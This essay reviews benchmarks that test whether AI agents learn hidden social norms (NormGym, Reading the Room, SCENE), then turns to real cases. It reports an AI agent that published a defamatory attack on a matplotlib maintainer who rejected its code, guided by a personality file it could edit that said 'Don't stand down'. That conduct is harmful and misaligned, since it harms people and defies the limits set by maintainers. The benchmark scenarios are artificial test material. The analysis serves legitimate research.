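Two overlapping teams, both mainly at Johns Hopkins University, published tests of this kind in autumn 2026. In *NormGym*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, the newcomer enters a simulated café where, for example, people may move only on even-numbered turns. In *Reading the Room*, by Wynn, Satija and colleagues, it joins a discussion whose members may refuse to talk to anyone who writes "a" instead of "velmish". These are silly rules, so a newcomer cannot work them out by asking what would help or harm anyone. Some of the discussion rules are more ordinary, such as opening with "Great question!",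 but a model still cannot know beforehand which phrase a group requires.

### A café with a hidden rule

NormGym is a grid world where, at each step, an agent moves up, down, left or right, or waits. It has ten floor plans, including a café, a bank and a library. Each contains six to ten agents in orange, green or blue shirts. Every agent has to reach something, such as the counter or a chair, and then leave. Simple planning programs control every agent except the newcomer.

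Each community has one hidden rule. Agents can always break it, but a red cross visible to everyone then appears on the offender for one step. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals. It loses 0.1 points per step, 5 for a collision and 20 for a violation, so one violation cancels the reward for a whole visit. The newcomer is told that a social norm may apply, but not which one.

The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. At each step it receives a picture of the scene and a list of everyone's positions, chooses an action, and writes down its current guess at the rule with a confidence between 0 and 1. One of the other agents ignores the rule, so the newcomer may see it get a cross.

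The researchers then freeze the newcomer's last guess and test whether the newcomer can act on it, in three new visits to the café and three to a place it has never seen. In every test, the shortest route breaks the rule, so the newcomer cannot comply by accident. A test counts as a *joint success* only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the rule.

The 50 rules fall into four families. The table gives the joint success of the three strongest models in the café.

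| Family (number of rules) | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access (12) | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% |
| Procedure (11) | Never move on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0.0% |
| Coordination (16) | The queue starts one step to the left, then runs straight back from the counter | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% |
| Allocation (11) | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% |
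| All (50) | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% |

The models mostly applied what they had learned to unfamiliar places, where Opus 5 scored 51.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol 40.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.7%. Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals in the café, so getting around was not the main difficulty. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, its joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7%, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. Four smaller models scored at most 3.3%, but they also reached no more than half of their goals, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they learn norms.

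People scored 88.0%, far higher than any of the models, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers kept only the best human performance on each rule. They did this to check that people could learn the rules at all. Fifty participants each attempted two rules from a set of 25, an average of four people per rule. If every attempt had an independent 41% chance of complete success, at least one of four attempts would succeed on 88% of the rules. The typical participant may therefore have done no better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

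The researchers also trained conventional reinforcement-learning agents from scratch, a separate one for each rule, for a million steps. These reached 8.0% or 12.7% joint success, depending on the network design. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the simpler design achieved all of its goals in the café but broke the rule nearly every time. With penalties, it achieved only 10.7% of its goals, waited on more than half of its steps, and never moved in about one test in five. Ho and colleagues distinguished between treating a rebuke as a penalty and treating it as a message. These agents had only the penalty to learn from, and many of them seem to have learned that doing nothing was safest.

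### Learning from one's own mistakes and from other people's

To track what the newcomers were learning, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade every guess from 1 to 7 by how closely it matched the true rule. Thirty people who reviewed a sample of these grades agreed with 70% of them and disagreed with 14%. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the rule and getting crosses.

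The guesses improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after it saw another agent get a cross, and hardly at all after it watched others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none of them got a cross. The model changed its guess only when one of its own moves drew a penalty.

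Every violation in NormGym draws a cross, so one unpunished counterexample should have been enough to reject a supposed rule. The model was told what a cross meant but not that every violation would draw one, so it may have had some reason to be cautious. But even if it had expected only 4% of violations to be punished, the rate at which littering drew rebukes in the Athens metro, the chance of 173 in a row going unpunished would have been less than one in a thousand.

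The design of the test may explain part of the difference between the newcomer's own violations and other agents'. The newcomer's memory contains its ten latest steps and up to five earlier ones at which it was penalized, but no record of other agents' crosses. The prompt also tells the newcomer when it has a cross, whereas it has to spot other agents' crosses in the picture. A model with a better memory might learn more from others. The 173 moves are harder to explain this way, because the newcomer could see at each step that people were moving and nobody was getting a cross.

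Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations. These are only their impressions of how they learned, but watching is the better strategy for a guest, who can learn a rule from a glare at someone else without breaking it.

### Rules that nobody enforces

The final guesses also included much that was not in the rule. Opus 5, the most successful model, often listed four or more rules for a community that had only one. Of all the rules it listed, 43% were invented and 29% restated its instructions. In one community where the queue bent to the left, it described the queue correctly, then added a required route to the exit and several areas to avoid. The newcomer in Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's apple game made the same kind of mistake.

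A newcomer has little reason to avoid such mistakes in NormGym, which penalizes a violation as heavily as 200 extra steps. It therefore makes sense to walk round an area that might be forbidden, as it did for the courtyard robot. The mistakes would matter more to a delivery company whose robot might take a detour round every rug, or to people living with a robot that mistook rules it had invented for their customs.

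### Practice at judging other people's moves

Li and colleagues tried to teach the skill to a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They trained it on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17, working with one family of rules at a time. Each exercise presented a single moment from a visit and the history before it. In one type, the model had to choose a good move that the rule allowed. In another, it had to judge whether someone else's next move would break the rule.

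The untrained model's joint success was 0.0%. Training it both to choose moves and to judge other agents' moves raised this to 13.7%, or seven of 51 tests. Training only on choosing moves raised it to 2.0%, training only on judging moves left it at zero, and a third exercise, picking the rule from a list, raised it to 3.9%. Better navigation may explain some of the improvement, since the share of goals reached rose from 23.5% to 44.1%. But it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the model trained only on choosing moves reached nearly as many goals (43.1%) with far less joint success.

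After training on both exercises, the model's accuracy at judging other agents' moves under unfamiliar rules rose from 53.4%, which is close to guessing, to 83.6%. But in the café, its beliefs about the rule still barely changed when it watched others. It had learned to judge other agents' behaviour when asked, but it did not use that ability to work out the rule. The researchers tried this training on only one model, and larger models might respond differently.

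### A discussion that shuts out rule-breakers

In the community debate, three language models discuss hard multiple-choice questions. Two instances of GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, play established members who know the group's rule and always follow it. Gemma-3 4B, a small Google model, plays the newcomer. All three first answer a question alone, then exchange their reasoning over three rounds and revise their answers.

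If the newcomer's latest message follows the rule, the members share their reasoning with it. Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer answers more questions correctly when it can see the members' reasoning, so it benefits from learning the rule. Over 50 questions, it starts by only watching and gradually takes part more often.

All 48 rules are about how to write. Some require a symbol, an emoji or a particular word, and others set the number of paragraphs or words. The strangest require made-up words, for example replacing every "and" with "drendal", or beginning and ending with "snondle". A refusal ("No response.") is much less informative than a red cross, because the cross appears straight after a single move, while the refusal follows an entire message and could be about anything in it.

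Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a memory of its last ten discussions, including what the members wrote and how they replied to the newcomer. This *memory-only* newcomer hardly ever followed the rule and answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, did not solve the problem.

The memory-only newcomer was at a disadvantage because its instructions did not mention that the group had rules, only that it should find constructive ways to restart the conversation if others would not engage. A person who kept receiving "No response." might also suspect a software fault before a missing emoji. This version therefore tests whether a model suspects that a rule exists, whereas the NormGym instructions reveal this. Real groups seldom announce that they have unwritten rules, so the debate is more realistic in this respect.

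### Normative modules

Wynn and colleagues then added a *normative module*, a separate component that edits the newcomer's messages to fit the group's rule before the members see them. They built four kinds of this module, which can run on a different model from the newcomer's.

| Module | How it works |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Rewrites the message to match the patterns in past conversations, without stating a rule |
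| Infer + Edit | Describes the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the message to fit the description |
| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with newcomer messages that met a refusal, infers the rule from the differences, then edits |
| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each member thinks the rule is and how strongly that member enforces it, combines this with its own guess, then edits |

Direct Edit worked best, although it is the only method that doesn't involve working out a rule. On average across the rules and the models that ran it, 61% of its messages followed the rule. The results of Infer + Edit depended heavily on the model, ranging from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma 4 31B, probably because a bad description at the first stage spoils the later steps. More elaborate reasoning about other minds did not help much. In a trial with six of the rules, the Theory of Mind module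 scored 20.0%, and adding a layer that estimated what the members thought of the newcomer raised this only to 21.1%.

Part of the difficulty was carrying out the rules. Messages followed rules requiring a small addition, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, 61% of the time, but rules requiring an exact count only 17% of the time. Using the word "true" exactly twice is hard for a language model even if it knows the rule. The debate had no equivalent of telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, so we can't tell from its scores whether a module failed to find the rule or failed to apply it.

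Some failures look even more superficial. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when the rule required it, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when the rule required that. The prompt that the Contrastive module used to edit messages also forbade special characters, although a third of the rules require a symbol or an emoji. This could explain some of the rules on which the module scored zero.

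### Copying habits along with the rule

A newcomer to a real group sees people's personal habits as well as the group's rules. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave individual members habits from the same list as the rules. For example, one member might always add a star while the rule required a lightning bolt, but nobody refused to talk to a newcomer who left out the star.

The modules over-imitated, copying the habits as well as the rule. Module-model pairs that followed the rule better also copied more of the habits, and many pairs copied the habits more often than they followed the rule. The modules that used refusals did somewhat better but still over-imitated.

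Their written descriptions of the rule show the same confusion. In the lightning bolt case, the Theory of Mind module's description also required every message to contain a star and the words "side" and "velmish". It included invented purposes for the symbols, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points. In another group, where the rule was to include a star, the Contrastive module's description gave "velmish", one member's habit, as the rule and omitted the star.

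Copying everything is a reasonable strategy if including extra features has no penalty. A newcomer that includes all four features will always satisfy the rule and get its answers, but it will never see any sign that three of them are unnecessary. To find out, it would have to leave something out on purpose. If it knew that exactly one of the four was required, two messages would be enough. It could leave out two features, see whether the members still replied to narrow the rule down to a pair, and then test one of that pair. None of the modules plans such an experiment, although the newcomer has up to 150 rounds to try one.

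To make copying a disadvantage, Wynn and colleagues limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or setting out their reasoning in at least twelve numbered steps. For nearly all combinations of module and model, the newcomer answered fewer questions correctly and followed the rule less often, although it could have skipped the habits and still followed the rule. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier tests, both measures fell by more than half.

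The researchers conclude that the modules kept copying even when this hurt their performance. The drop is only indirect evidence, because a required star is also harder to notice in a conversation full of sonnets, so some modules may have missed the rule rather than run out of words.

### Children copy needless actions too

Research on children gives a reason to be careful about calling this a failure. *The rationality of (over)imitation* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) describes a typical experiment. A child watches someone get a reward through a series of actions, one of which contributes nothing. Most children then copy the useless action too. If a puppet takes a turn and leaves out that action, they often protest unprompted, as though the puppet had broken a rule.

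Confusion about cause and effect does not seem to explain why children copy unnecessary actions. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of the children copied at least one unnecessary action, and those who copied an action later rated it as more irrational than those who had not. Adults in several cultures also over-imitate, but chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip the unnecessary step and go straight for the reward, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*.

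Psychologists and the debate researchers define over-imitation slightly differently. Psychologists consider a copied action needless if it does not help to reach the goal, while the debate researchers consider a copied habit needless if nobody enforces it. Writing "velmish" is needless by the psychologists' standard even where it is the rule. A child who copies a needless action in an unfamiliar setting may therefore be making a reasonable guess that people there expect it, and would sometimes be right.

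Children differ from the modules mainly in how they respond to other considerations. In an earlier experiment by Keupp and others, cited by Wynn and colleagues, preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying meant losing something they could see and wanted. The debate agents did not hold back in this way, but the comparison is loose because all they had to discourage them was a word limit in a prompt. The children also had far less to work out than a newcomer faced with two members, a rule and several habits.

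### Why GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to resist distraction

NormGym also tests the effect of distracting habits, and its result seems to contradict the result of the community debate. Li and colleagues took eight rules on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 100% and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. In some communities they always left by the same door, and in others they paused after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% on six of the eight rules, and it never mistook the habit for the rule.

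Its score fell on the other two, both of which forbade a particular door. In one, the model took the other agents' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door.

Much of the contradiction arises because the tests count different things. Joint success in NormGym depends on reaching the goals and obeying the rule. A newcomer that copied the habit of pausing after every move would arrive later but could still score 100%. In the communities where everyone used the same door, the newcomer had instructions about which door to use, so it could not have copied the habit without failing its task. The six perfect scores therefore show that GPT-5.6 Sol could find and follow the rule despite the distraction, but not that it refrained from copying. The debate measured copying directly. NormGym's analysis of the models' final guesses, with its many invented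 rules, fits the debate results quite well.

The remaining difference could have several causes. GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the models in the debate, where a 4-billion-parameter newcomer relied on modules that ran on small or mid-sized models. The researchers had also picked the eight rules because GPT-5.6 Sol already handled them perfectly. A cross points to one move, while a refusal could be about any feature of a message. In the debate, the habits came from the same list as the rules and looked just like them, whereas a rhythm of pauses looks little like a rule about doors. Direct Edit also over-imitated partly because its prompt told it to match the group's patterns.

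On the other hand, the distracting habit should have looked more like a norm in NormGym, where every agent had it, than in the debate, where only one member did. But the Theory of Mind module received the debate members' messages without names, so it could not easily detect that only one of them ever used a star.

Running GPT-5.6 Sol as the newcomer in the debate, with and without habits, would show how much the results depend on the model. It would be even easier to count how often GPT-5.6 Sol starts to behave like the other agents in NormGym, since the program already records every move.

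### What the newcomers never had to do

Both tests leave out much of what makes a real group difficult. Newcomers did not have to read faces, because the sanctions were a red cross in NormGym and a fixed phrase in the debate. They also could not ask anyone what the rule was. Debate newcomers never saw anyone else receive a refusal, since the members always complied, so the debate cannot test whether a model learns from sanctions against others. NormGym can test this, but it has no spoken or written reactions to interpret. Both tests measure only obedience, although the NormGym researchers count the ability to sanction others appropriately as part of normative competence.

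In both tests, the rule never changed, everyone who enforced it agreed on it, and every violation drew a sanction while no allowed action did. A newcomer could therefore treat the absence of a cross as proof that a move was allowed, which would be a serious mistake on a station platform. It would be easy to make crosses in NormGym as rare as rebukes in the Athens metro, and to add a few undeserved ones. Rarer crosses might make little difference to the models that ignored 173 unpunished moves, since they learned so little from such moves anyway. But undeserved crosses could mislead them badly, because they learn mostly from the penalties they receive themselves.

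## Mockery, silence and refusal: AI agents in online groups

Members of an online group rarely mark a mistake as clearly as the red cross in NormGym does. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) draws on studies in which groups responded to violations with downvotes, indirect replies and selective silence more than with open correction.

Moderators give a clearer signal when they delete a comment. *The internet's hidden rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018), one of the works behind SCENE, used removed comments to recover unwritten norms on Reddit, a site made up of many separate communities. Removals are useful evidence because each one singles out a comment, which makes it much easier to tell what the moderator was reacting to. An analyst can look for patterns in the removed comments and then compare communities. If one community removes jokes that the others tolerate, the rule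 is probably local, and if nearly all of them remove the same kind of insult, they probably share a rule. Chandrasekharan and colleagues distinguished violations at three such scales, which they call micro, meso and macro.

This only works for someone who can see the removed comments. An ordinary newcomer sees only the comments that were left up, so they rarely see a norm being broken. Removals also reflect the judgement of moderators, who may object to different things than the members do. A chat among friends usually has no moderator.

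### A chat with a hidden custom

SCENE is a test for that last kind of group. It puts an AI model into a simulated chat with three or four other members, who follow a custom that none of them mentions. Each scenario combines an event, such as the release of exam results, with a norm, a situation that prompts the newcomer to act, and a type of sanction. In some scenarios the newcomer also sees another member break the norm and get sanctioned before its own first move. (Jacniacki and Bilski count 21,952 valid combinations, which cannot be right, because the options they list multiply to only 15,288.)

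A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes each scenario in two steps. It first invents the setting and the members without knowing the norm, so that the description the newcomer reads cannot reveal it. Then it receives the norm and writes each member secret instructions on how to follow it and how to react when someone breaks it. The same model plays all these members. The newcomer's instructions are to respond as it naturally would and to write short messages that fit the chat, with no mention of a norm. Whenever another member does something, the newcomer can send a message, add an emoji or do nothing. The chat ends after at most eight turns.

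The 14 norms form seven opposed pairs. One group of friends responds to bad news with dark jokes, while another expects sympathy. Some groups want one-line answers and others want full explanations, and some use first names where others use titles. A model that always writes friendly, helpful paragraphs will do well in one group and badly in its opposite, which helps to separate learning from luck. A model can still follow a norm by luck, though. In one published chat, where every joke needed a marker such as a clown emoji, Gemini 3.1 Pro didn't break the norm because it spent the whole conversation fixing a billing fault and made no jokes.

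Members can sanction a breach in six ways. They can say outright what was wrong, hint at it, change the subject or carry on as if the message had not been sent. Two or more can react with an emoji, or members can parody the offender by repeating the phrase in mock capitals or silly spelling. The meaning of these signals depends on the group. A skull emoji is a rebuke in some scenarios, but in groups where jokes must be marked, it can show that a message is a joke.

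### Who backs down, and who learns by watching

Jacniacki and Bilski ran 1,000 episodes with each of six models and measured three things. The *repair rate* is how often the newcomer apologises, retracts or changes its manner within three turns of a sanction. To find out whether newcomers also learn from watching, they counted how often the other members had demonstrated the norm before the newcomer first broke it, and compared this with how it behaved afterwards:

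*later breach rate = breaches after the first one / all actions after the first one*

A newcomer that breaks the norm, then breaks it again in two of its next six actions, has a rate of one third. If newcomers learn by example, the number of demonstrations should correlate negatively with this rate.

| Model | Repair rate | Correlation between earlier demonstrations and later breaches |
|---|---|---|
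| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Only the first two correlations differ clearly from zero. Even these two models needed rebukes. Members sanctioned Claude Opus 4.7 in 547 of its 1,000 episodes and Mistral Medium 3.1 in 573, so the best model's advantage came almost entirely from what it did after a rebuke.

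The correlation is also weaker evidence of learning than it looks. A model tends to first break a norm that suits its habits late, after many demonstrations, and seldom breaks it again. This produces a negative correlation even if the model learned nothing by watching. But the same effect should appear in the other four models, and their correlations are close to zero, so Opus and Gemini probably did learn something. A cleaner test would compare chats in which the newcomer first saw somebody else sanctioned with chats in which it did not. Jacniacki and Bilski built both kinds into their scenarios but do not report the comparison.

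The type of sanction also mattered. Models repaired 80.4% of the time after a direct callout and 61.4% after parody, the least effective of the six. Jacniacki and Bilski suggest that models often fail to recognise irony as disapproval. Callouts may also work better because they name the offence and sometimes the remedy, while parody, such as repeating someone's words in mock capitals, leaves the target to work out what was wrong.

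### Too casual for a formal group

The third measure compares how well models complied with the two norms in a pair. Averaged over the six models, compliance was 99.3% in groups that used informal address and 64.3% in groups that used formal address. Every model showed this gap, which ranged from 27 to 44 percentage points. Models also complied more often where the group wanted a written reply (97.1%) than where an emoji was enough (82.6%), and more often where it wanted long answers (91.3%) than short ones (81.7%), although their instructions asked for short messages.

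The 99.3% is therefore weak evidence of learning, because a model that ignored the group could have scored nearly as well. Jacniacki and Bilski attribute the gap to the model's default casual manner, which they say overrides the evidence in the chat. The scenarios may also have widened the gap. Gemini 3 Flash generates the setting before it is given the norm, and in all three published chats the members appear under their first names. In a formal group with such a member list, a newcomer would have to learn everyone's title and surname from the conversation before using them.

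### The same model as cast and judge

Gemini 3 Flash also judges what counts as a breach, a sanction or a repair. Jacniacki and Bilski acknowledge that its judgements might be biased towards Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model, although that model came second. A more serious problem is that the judge is given the norm and the planned sanction before the chat, which may bias its judgements towards the expected result.

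One of the published transcripts gives some reason to doubt the judge's labels. The norm was to answer factual questions in a word or a line, and the sanction was to ignore the offender. Asked whether a test system was working, Claude Opus 4.7 replied in 15 words, which the judge labelled a breach. Another member then offered to run some more tests, which the judge labelled a sanction. The judge counted Opus's next message as a concise repair, although it was longer than the breach. An ordinary reader would probably see colleagues fixing a fault and no disapproval.

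Models' messages vary in length and tone anyway, as people's do, so some repairs would have happened without any sanction. SCENE can't show how many, because it has no set of chats in which members let breaches pass. This problem should affect the ranking of the models less than the percentages. The comparison between types of sanction is less reliable, because the judge found the planned type in only 71.6% of the episodes with a breach.

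The simulated members are also unusually consistent. They broke their own norm in 2.1% of episodes, and when the newcomer broke it, they sanctioned the newcomer in some way more than 99% of the time. Each chat is short and in English, and involves only one norm. Real groups have many norms, some of which apply only to certain members, and people can message an offender privately.

### A sanction as information

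None of the six models received a reward or a penalty during a chat, and their *weights*, the numbers a model acquires in training, did not change. So mockery could influence them only as more text to read. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, propose that sanctions work this way on people as well as machines. In their theory, first published in 2024, people act by completing patterns, much as a language model continues a text. In effect, they ask themselves what a person like them does in a situation like this.

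A sanction, in this theory, is socially caused information that reverses which of two actions is more likely:

*without the sanction: P(action A | context) > P(action B | context)*

*with the sanction: P(action A | context + sanction) < P(action B | context + sanction)*

Suppose someone in a chat has failed an exam, and an agent would send sympathy with probability 0.8 and a dry joke with probability 0.2. The agent then reads that two members have mocked a third for being sympathetic, and the probabilities change to 0.3 and 0.7. The mockery was a sanction for the agent, although nobody had addressed the agent and it had lost no points. If the probability of sympathy had fallen only to 0.6, the mockery would not be a sanction under this definition. The agent would still count as sensitive to a sanction under the weaker condition that Leibo and colleagues used in 2024, which requires only that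 the disapproved action become less likely.

The formula alone is too broad. A friend's remark that a café has closed is also socially caused information that changes where people go, but it conveys no disapproval. Excluding such cases requires the verbal definition in both papers, an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval.

A sanction differs most clearly from a numerical reward when its target never hears it. Leibo and colleagues give the example of telling a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The remark does nothing to the prime minister, but it changes what the friend considers acceptable in a prime minister. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a penalty teaches only the agent that receives it. In the theory, people also learn what a signal means from their group, which suits online settings where a skull emoji can be a rebuke or a joke.

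This account fits language models well, because the weights of most models stay fixed while people use them. A rebuke in the transcript can change the model's next message, whereas a numerical penalty would have no effect until somebody retrained the model. But the lesson disappears with the transcript unless the system stores it and retrieves it later. The theory includes such a memory. In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on the table. She would normally take the apple, but if she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she takes the banana.

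Leibo and colleagues expect habits in a model's weights to override rules in its context when the two conflict, and they expect those habits to change through repetition rather than argument. That could explain why the models in SCENE stayed casual among people who used titles. The models had practiced being casual a great deal in training, and they saw at most eight turns of evidence against it in the chat.

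### A refusal at matplotlib

In February 2026 an AI agent met disapproval from a real group, the volunteer maintainers who decide which code to accept into matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. One of them, Scott Shambaugh, turned down a contribution from the agent, called MJ Rathbun, and it published an attack on him. Shambaugh reconstructed what had happened in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* and three further posts.

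Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, notes that the agent had responded to a request for a small speed improvement labelled "Good first issue". The rule against its contribution was in writing. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), a comparison of open-source projects' AI policies, quotes matplotlib's guide for contributors, which forbids bots and agents from interacting directly with the project and warns that maintainers may ban people who use AI irresponsibly. Matplotlib's policy was the only one in the comparison with an explicit ban on agents and stated consequences.

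The purpose of the task was harder for an outsider to see, since a newcomer that looked only at the code would have seen a job that somebody wanted done. Shambaugh had found the improvement himself and spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to make it. He wanted to give a beginner an easy way into the project, so finished code from an agent defeated the purpose.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, in which it accused Shambaugh of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, and mixed material about him from the internet with invented details. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including "Fight back". Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (2026) preserves the apology that followed, in which the agent wrote that maintainers have good reasons for setting limits and that it should have asked for clarification.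 However, the attack stayed online, and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer calls*. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an agent work for days with little supervision and gives it a personality file, which the agent can edit. The file that the operator published included the line "Don't stand down", along with instructions not to let humans or AI intimidate it and not to be an asshole. The operator denied having ordered or reviewed the attack and did not know when the line about standing down was added.

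It is still unclear how far the agent acted alone. Activity records that Shambaugh collected show that it published the attack eight hours into 59 hours of continuous work, which suggests that it was running by itself but does not rule out a human instruction. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The operator switched between models from several companies, so the incident is weak evidence about any one of them.

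If the agent did act alone, the theory of Leibo and colleagues suggests how the refusal could have backfired. The agent's context contained both the refusal and the personality file, and a file that describes opposition as bullying makes the agent more likely to continue with a counter-attack than a retreat.

### Noticing disapproval and accepting it

An agent can detect disapproval without treating it as a reason to change, as MJ Rathbun did at first. The agent was largely right about why Shambaugh had closed its request, complaining in its post that he did so because an AI had made it. But it took the refusal as evidence about him. Participants in experiments by Radkani and colleagues likewise took punishment as evidence about the authority who imposed it when they already believed that the punished act was harmless.

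SCENE scores only behaviour, so it cannot distinguish a model that fails to detect a sanction from one that refuses to accept it. A model that carries on after a parody may have missed the joke, or it may have understood the joke and ignored it. The formula for a sanction has the same limitation, since it does not count a rebuke that an agent understands and defies as a sanction for that agent. Researchers could separate the two cases by asking the model privately what the group had objected to, much as NormGym prompts for a guess at the rule after every step.

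The distinction matters because more acceptance is not always better. An agent that gave in to everyone would have a perfect repair rate. Under one of SCENE's norms, the target of a remark should answer it and everyone else should stay out. A model that speaks up for the target breaches this norm, and backing down afterwards counts as a repair. Jacniacki and Bilski do not present their scores as a measure of moral judgement, and they warn that agents better at inferring norms may also be more likely to copy toxic behaviour.

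An agent can also comply with a refusal that it does not accept. MJ Rathbun could have withdrawn its code, asked for the reason and offered the work elsewhere. It would have lost very little, since the maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth adding. Its later apology does not prove that it had accepted the refusal. When it reported the criticism to its operator, the operator answered, "you should act more professional", and the apology may have been a response to that instruction. SCENE's judge would probably have counted the apology as a repair whether or not the agent had accepted the refusal.

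Shambaugh wrote his reply to the agent mostly to teach other agents that might later read the page how to behave in such projects. In the terms of Leibo and colleagues, he was sanctioning for an audience. He estimates that a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked to its blog and not to his account or the original discussion. The news site Ars Technica then published quotations that an AI had made up and attributed to him, and had to withdraw the article. An agent searching the web for the customs of open-source projects might come across the blog's attack on Shambaugh before the rule he was trying to teach.

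## A blocked delivery robot in Philadelphia, and other encounters in the street

On 14 October 2026, Carolyn Marvin, a 78-year-old retired professor of communications, left a flu-shot appointment in central Philadelphia, saw a delivery robot coming along the pavement and stood in its way. She had been doing this for months whenever she had time, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026). She had been there "quite a long time" when police officers asked her to step aside and let the robot finish its delivery. She refused repeatedly, and they arrested her.

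The officers were responding to a report of "criminal mischief involving a robot", but they cited Marvin for disorderly conduct, according to Tech Times UK's *Retired Professor, 78, Arrested After Blocking Uber Eats Robot* (2026). Marvin, who used to teach a course on freedom of expression, argues that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects her protest. She plans to fight the ticket, according to KYW Newsradio's *Retired Penn professor arrested for blocking delivery robot* (2026). She told Sottile (2026), in *This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot*, that she had thought she had "more rights than the robot did" and that she intends to block a robot again.

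Marvin objects to companies replacing human couriers with machines to make more money. The robots, which Avride makes and operates for Uber Eats, had arrived in Philadelphia in March. She says she takes care to leave room for pedestrians, and she enjoys the conversations that her protests start.

The views of passers-by are less clear. A small crowd watched the police order her to move (Wilkins, 2026, *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*), but people also stop to watch things they have no opinion about. Online, one commenter called her a heroine and another thought she should have destroyed the robot, while critics complained that she might be delaying somebody's medicine and called her a "Robotic Karen". A few comments selected by newspapers can't show how opinion in the city is divided, and some commenters may never have encountered a delivery robot.

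Avride had explained this kind of behaviour in the spring, in a statement Sauertieg quotes in *Philadelphians Are Yet Again Beating Up Robots*. The company said that when robots are new to an area, some people step in front of them to "test" how they react, and that this is an expected phase. The statement, which was not about Marvin, fits her badly because by October she had stepped in front of the robot often enough to know exactly how it would react.

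### Four explanations for one obstruction

The robot had much less information than the reporters did. Avride's robots have cameras, satellite positioning and sensors for avoiding pedestrians and vehicles, and they can signal when they need assistance, according to 6abc's *Center City Philadelphia puts Uber's delivery bot to the test*. This equipment lets a robot detect a person ahead and stop, but not find out why the person is there.

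| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The person is merely in the way | They stay put when the robot steers to one side | Go round |
| They are complaining about its driving | They step in front after a bump or a close pass | Slow down and leave more room |
| People there think robots do not belong on the pavement | Many different people block robots, however well the robots drive, and let human couriers through | Leave, and have the company talk to residents |
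| One person is running a campaign | The same person is behind most of the blockings | Take another route, and count one opinion |

Marvin was blocking the way on purpose, which a robot could have discovered by steering to one side. He would presumably have moved with it to stop it, whereas someone waiting for a friend would have stayed where they were.

The timing of a person's reaction helps to identify whether they are objecting to how a robot drives. Li Gordon-Washington kicked a robot by reflex after it bumped into her from behind, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026). A log of the robot's movements would show a collision just before that kick. A log would probably show nothing similar before Marvin's protests, because she blocked robots on sight. Avride could also run an experiment in which half its robots drove more slowly and gave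 people more room for a month. If people were objecting to the driving, they should block those robots less often than the others.

When Gordon-Washington tried to report the collision, nobody seemed to know which government agency, if any, took such complaints. If people have nowhere to complain, the company's records will show that they kicked or blocked its robots, but seldom why.

Some people in Philadelphia reacted to the robots with surprise or playfulness rather than disapproval. Lindsay Ouellette had used delivery robots in experiments for her doctorate, but the first one she met in the street still startled her, Billy Penn (2026) reports. In 6abc's video, one man playfully pretends to kick a robot and another sits on it. In *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia*, Chebanenko (2026) reports that two people kicked a robot until it fell over and then set it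 back on its wheels. They may have felt sorry, or picking it up may have been part of the joke.

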